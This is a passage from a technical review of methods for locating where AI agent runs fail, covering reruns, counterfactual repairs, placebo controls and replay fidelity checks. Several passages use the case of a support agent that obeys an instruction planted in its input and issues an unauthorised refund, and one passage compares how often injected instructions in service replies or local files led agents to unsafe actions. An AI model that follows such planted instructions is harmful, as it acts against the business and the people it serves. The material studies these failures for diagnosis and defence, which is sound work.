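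The text-game runs had another clue to where the error was inserted, because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after it in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both scored almost 100%. When they added reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. A high score on these runs is therefore weak evidence that a model can find mistakes an agent makes on its own.

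Many natural failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by simulated customer-service agents and looked for the earliest database change after which correct actions could no longer reach the goal. They found one in only 66 runs, or 11%. Usually the agent had stopped while the goal was still reachable. By convention, such a failure is labelled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs, but it did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step.

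The share can be much higher than 11%; for GPT-4.1 in a simulated telecom help desk, it was 87%. When agents do make real mistakes, several attributions may be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) blames much of the models' poor performance on benchmarks that allow only one answer.

Some methods use the transcript to predict the result of a rerun. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to correct a step and predict how the run would then have ended. This improved accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27%, but the model can mispredict what the agents would have done next.

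### Deciding again

Shah's program runs the agent again instead of guessing. It restores a run to just before a chosen step, has the agent decide again and lets it continue to the end. One rerun would prove little because the agent's choices are partly random, so the program repeats this many times. For a run that ended badly, the effect of step *k* is

P(bad outcome | step *k* decided again) − 1.

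Suppose the support agent gives in to the planted instruction 60% of the time and always carries out its decision. Many reruns from each step would give these results:

| Step decided again | Reruns that end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| 2. Decide | 60% | −40 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order (step 1) seems to matter as much as the decision (step 2), but only because rerunning from step 1 also reruns the decision. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero, which here is step 2.

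This rule works well in the example, but its result can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of noticing the trick at step 3 and cancelling. A dozen reruns from step 3 might all end in a refund, which would put the point of commitment at step 2. A thousand reruns would reveal the 10% chance and move the point of commitment to step 3, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

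The rule also fails if the agent follows the planted instruction every time. Every row of the table would then be 100%, so no step would show an effect, even though the instruction is plainly the cause. Rerunning the agent's decisions can only identify steps where chance affected the outcome. To find other causes, the program also lets a developer force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on. Deleting the instruction from the history would show its effect directly.

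Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. Suppose each goes wrong 30% of the time and a run fails only if both do. If both went wrong in a run, rerunning it from the earlier step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%. Rerunning it from the later step, with the earlier mistake still in place, lowers the rate to 30%. These effects of 91 and 70 points add up to 161, more than the 91 points to be explained. Shapley values split the 91 points equally, giving each step 45.5. In a test with this structure, the program's estimates were 44 and 45 points for these two steps and almost zero for an irrelevant third step.

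Shah checked the program only on small artificial models with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown. The program also requires tools that are safe to run repeatedly. Otherwise, finding out why an agent issued a customer one refund could mean issuing a hundred real ones.

### Rescue without a fault

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests a step in a failed run by replacing it with a better one instead of letting the agent decide again. A language model proposes three corrections, and the program works out how the run would have continued after each. If at least one turns the failure into a success, the step counts as responsible. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on maths, coding and web-search tasks.

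That is useful for someone who wants working runs, but the rule can also pick out a step that had nothing wrong with it, because changing that step would have prevented the failure. In the refund example, replacing the order lookup with "pass this customer to a human" would have saved the money, even though looking up the order was the right thing to do.

Luck can produce the same mistake. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failed runs by agents doing simulated office work for an online shop. They restored each run to a randomly chosen step, had the agent take exactly the same action as before and let it continue. It succeeded 27.7% of the time. If every step had that chance, at least one of three such reruns would succeed with probability

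1 − (1 − 0.277)³ ≈ 62%.

The chances differ from step to step, so the true figure would be lower, but it would be at least 27.7%. A rule that requires one success in three would often lead to blaming a step whose "correction" left it unchanged.

These percentages come from different tasks. Luck of this kind matters less in CausalFlow's coding tests, where the program just runs the new code. In the other tests, a model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. When people checked some of these predictions on the web-search tasks, they agreed with about 86% to 91% of them.

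CausalFlow's own figures also suggest that the rule counts too many steps as causes of failure. In 100 failed runs on school maths problems, with five proposed corrections per step, 615 steps had at least two corrections that worked, or more than six steps per run. A good enough replacement at almost any step could probably lead to the right answer, since a typical solution to a school maths problem seems unlikely to contain six separate mistakes.

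The model that writes the corrections is given the right answer but instructed not to use it directly. On one set of web-search questions, 63% of the corrections worked when the model had the answer and 41% when it didn't. On maths problems, having the answer made almost no difference. Bonagiri and colleagues report that 68% to 84% of the steps they flagged were correctly flagged, depending on the task. But they count a step as correctly flagged if some replacement for it makes the run succeed, which could include steps that didn't cause the failure.

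Canale and Soulis deal with luck by using a placebo. They measure

success rate after the new action − success rate after the agent's original action,

with five reruns for each, starting from the same step. In one of their runs, the agent's only final error was a missing or incomplete email to a customer. Several models proposed repairs:

| Proposed repair | Success with the repair | Success with the original action |
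|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Under CausalFlow's rule, the single success at step 34 would be enough to count that step as a cause of the failure. At step 42, the agent's own action led to success in three of five reruns, and the proposed repair succeeded less often. With only five reruns, a difference of one success means little, so only the email is a convincing repair.

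Grok 4.7 was the best of 13 models at proposing repairs, raising the success rate by 51.3 points on average, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A model's agreement with the others about where a run went wrong was a poor guide to whether it could fix the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of runs, the highest rate, but ranked eighth for repairs.

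A placebo controls for luck, but an intervention can still work at a step that contains no mistake, as with the order lookup. Canale and Soulis accept that an intervention can score well without being made at the original cause. In 17 of the failures they studied, the agent never opened an attached image. Telling it to look often fixed the failure, but that instruction could be added at many steps, none of which need contain a mistake.

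### Checking the replay itself

All these methods assume that a restored run is the same as the run that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should measure whether it is.

One study had a language model sort more than 3,100 agent runs into seven types of failure, including the accumulation of errors in the agent's history. Long runs contain more errors, but they also contain more text and may involve harder tasks. A judge who only reads transcripts of finished runs can't tell which of these made the agent fail. Hiding the outcome from the judge wouldn't help, because these factors would still occur together in the same runs.

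Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to freeze a run partway through, change only the part of its history that the explanation mentions, and let the same agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

- correct the errors in the history
- keep the text but attribute it to someone else, such as a user instead of the agent
- replace the history with harmless text of the same length
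- insert an error that wasn't there

If correcting the errors helps but shortening the history doesn't, the errors explain the failure better than the history's length does. The source of an error can matter too. In one experiment, identically worded false claims appeared either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, tool or memory. Changing the source raised the rate of open correction by 23 to 93 points.

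Editing an agent's history doesn't undo its actions. If the agent deleted a file and we remove the deletion from its history, the file will still be missing when the agent continues, which won't match what it has read. We can learn the effect of what the agent sees, given the damage already done. To find the total effect of the deletion, we have to restart from before it happened.

The main proposed requirement is a replay certificate, which measures how closely restored runs match the original. A claim about one particular run requires an exact replay with the same random draws, but a claim about success rates only requires repeated runs to produce the same mix of outcomes.

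The researchers show why this matters with 24 states from a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference had to come from the environment. After saving a snapshot of each state, they used a digital fingerprint to confirm that the restored copies were identical. They then continued from the copies and compared the results with the live run.

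| Comparison | Diverged when 5% of tool calls fail | Diverged when 20% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot and live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating all earlier steps, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot with the random stream restored, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots had not saved the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers. A number called the seed determines this sequence. The restored copies used the same seed but started from a different point in the sequence from the one the live run had reached, so a tool call that failed in the live run could succeed in a copy. When the researchers also saved the position, every divergence disappeared.

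An engineer who restores five copies and finds them identical might well conclude that the replay was faithful, even if all five went wrong in the same way. Only comparing the copies with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning, reveals the problem.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge an important limit of the experiment. The fixed program retried failed calls, and its final result matched the live run every time. Checking only final results would have missed the divergence, but we also don't know how much such divergence would change a real agent's behaviour. The experiment shows that identical-looking snapshots can replay wrongly, but not that published replay studies are wrong.

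Exact replay may be impossible when another company runs the model. When the researchers repeated requests to one hosted model with the same seed, none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 pairs matched. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that users of hosted models will often have to settle for comparing rates.

Canale and Soulis meet this standard fairly well. Their simulated office is deterministic, they rebuild each state by repeating the earlier actions, and they check that every tool result is identical to the last character. They measure success rates, which don't require the agent to repeat its own random draws. Shah's program can report how often a replayed agent takes the same action, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the paper gives no figure.

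### What counts of failure types show

Developers with thousands of failed runs may care more about recurring problems than about any single failure. A common approach is to define types of failure and count how often each occurs. The best-known scheme for teams of agents is MAST, published in 2025. Researchers derived its 14 types of failure from 150 runs, and the scheme now covers more than 1,600. The types include breakdowns in coordination, failures to verify work, and mistakes by individual models.

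Developers can use such counts to decide where to look, but a common type of failure may not be a common cause of failed runs. The MAST paper reports that verification failures are frequent even in successful runs. For example, agents might skip a check in 60 of 100 failed runs but also in 50 of 100 successful ones.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the check | 60 | 50 | 55% |
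| Did the check | 40 | 50 | 44% |

The check was missing in 60% of the failures, but that share overstates how many of them the missing check caused. If the runs without a check had failed at the same rate as the others, about 49 of them would have failed instead of 60. The excess is about 11 failures, or 11% of the total, and even that is too high if agents skip more checks on hard tasks.

The counts can also reflect the benchmark's design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of 24,000 runs in which many agents faced planted instructions. They asked whether the instructions were more dangerous in replies from online services or in local files, including the agent's memory and descriptions of its tools. Replies from services carried the instruction in 84.9% of the attacked runs that ended in unsafe actions, but 84.6% of the tasks had put the instruction there, so the high share is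 not strong evidence that online services are more dangerous.

After adjustment for the type of attack and the type of risky behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for services as for local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore don't show that either route is more dangerous. The researchers had also required that they be able to locate the agent's first contact with the instruction at least 70% of the time. For local files they located it 69.3% of the time, so they declared that the comparison could not be evaluated.

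### Changing one factor over many runs

To find out what causes a recurring failure, researchers can change one thing and rerun many tasks. MAST's researchers changed the design of their systems, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp report gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. These results support the changes but don't confirm the labels on the earlier failures, because a new design may help for reasons unrelated to the type of failure that inspired it.

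ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents, isolates the effect of an agent's earlier fixes on its later ones. The agent has to fix several bugs in the same software, one after another. Normally it works on the code as its own earlier fixes left it. In a second version of the test, the researchers replace those fixes with correct ones before each new bug. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that agents fixed 36.5% of bugs when working from their own fixes and 58.9% when working from the correct ones.

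The failure rates are therefore 41.1% and 63.5%. If both rates cover the same bugs, at least 35% of the failures with inherited code, (63.5 − 41.1)/63.5, would not have happened with correct code. By the reasoning used earlier for two software releases, the true share could be as high as 93%. ChainSWE attributes 48% of later failures to inherited code, which is within this range. This figure may be above the minimum partly because the first bug in each series inherits nothing, so counting its failures in the overall rates lowers the minimum.

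This experiment changes the state of the software, not just what the agent reads about its past. It shows that earlier bad fixes make later bugs harder to fix, but not which earlier fix caused a given failure. A developer could find out by replacing one earlier fix at a time and rerunning the agent on the later bug, with a placebo rerun for comparison.
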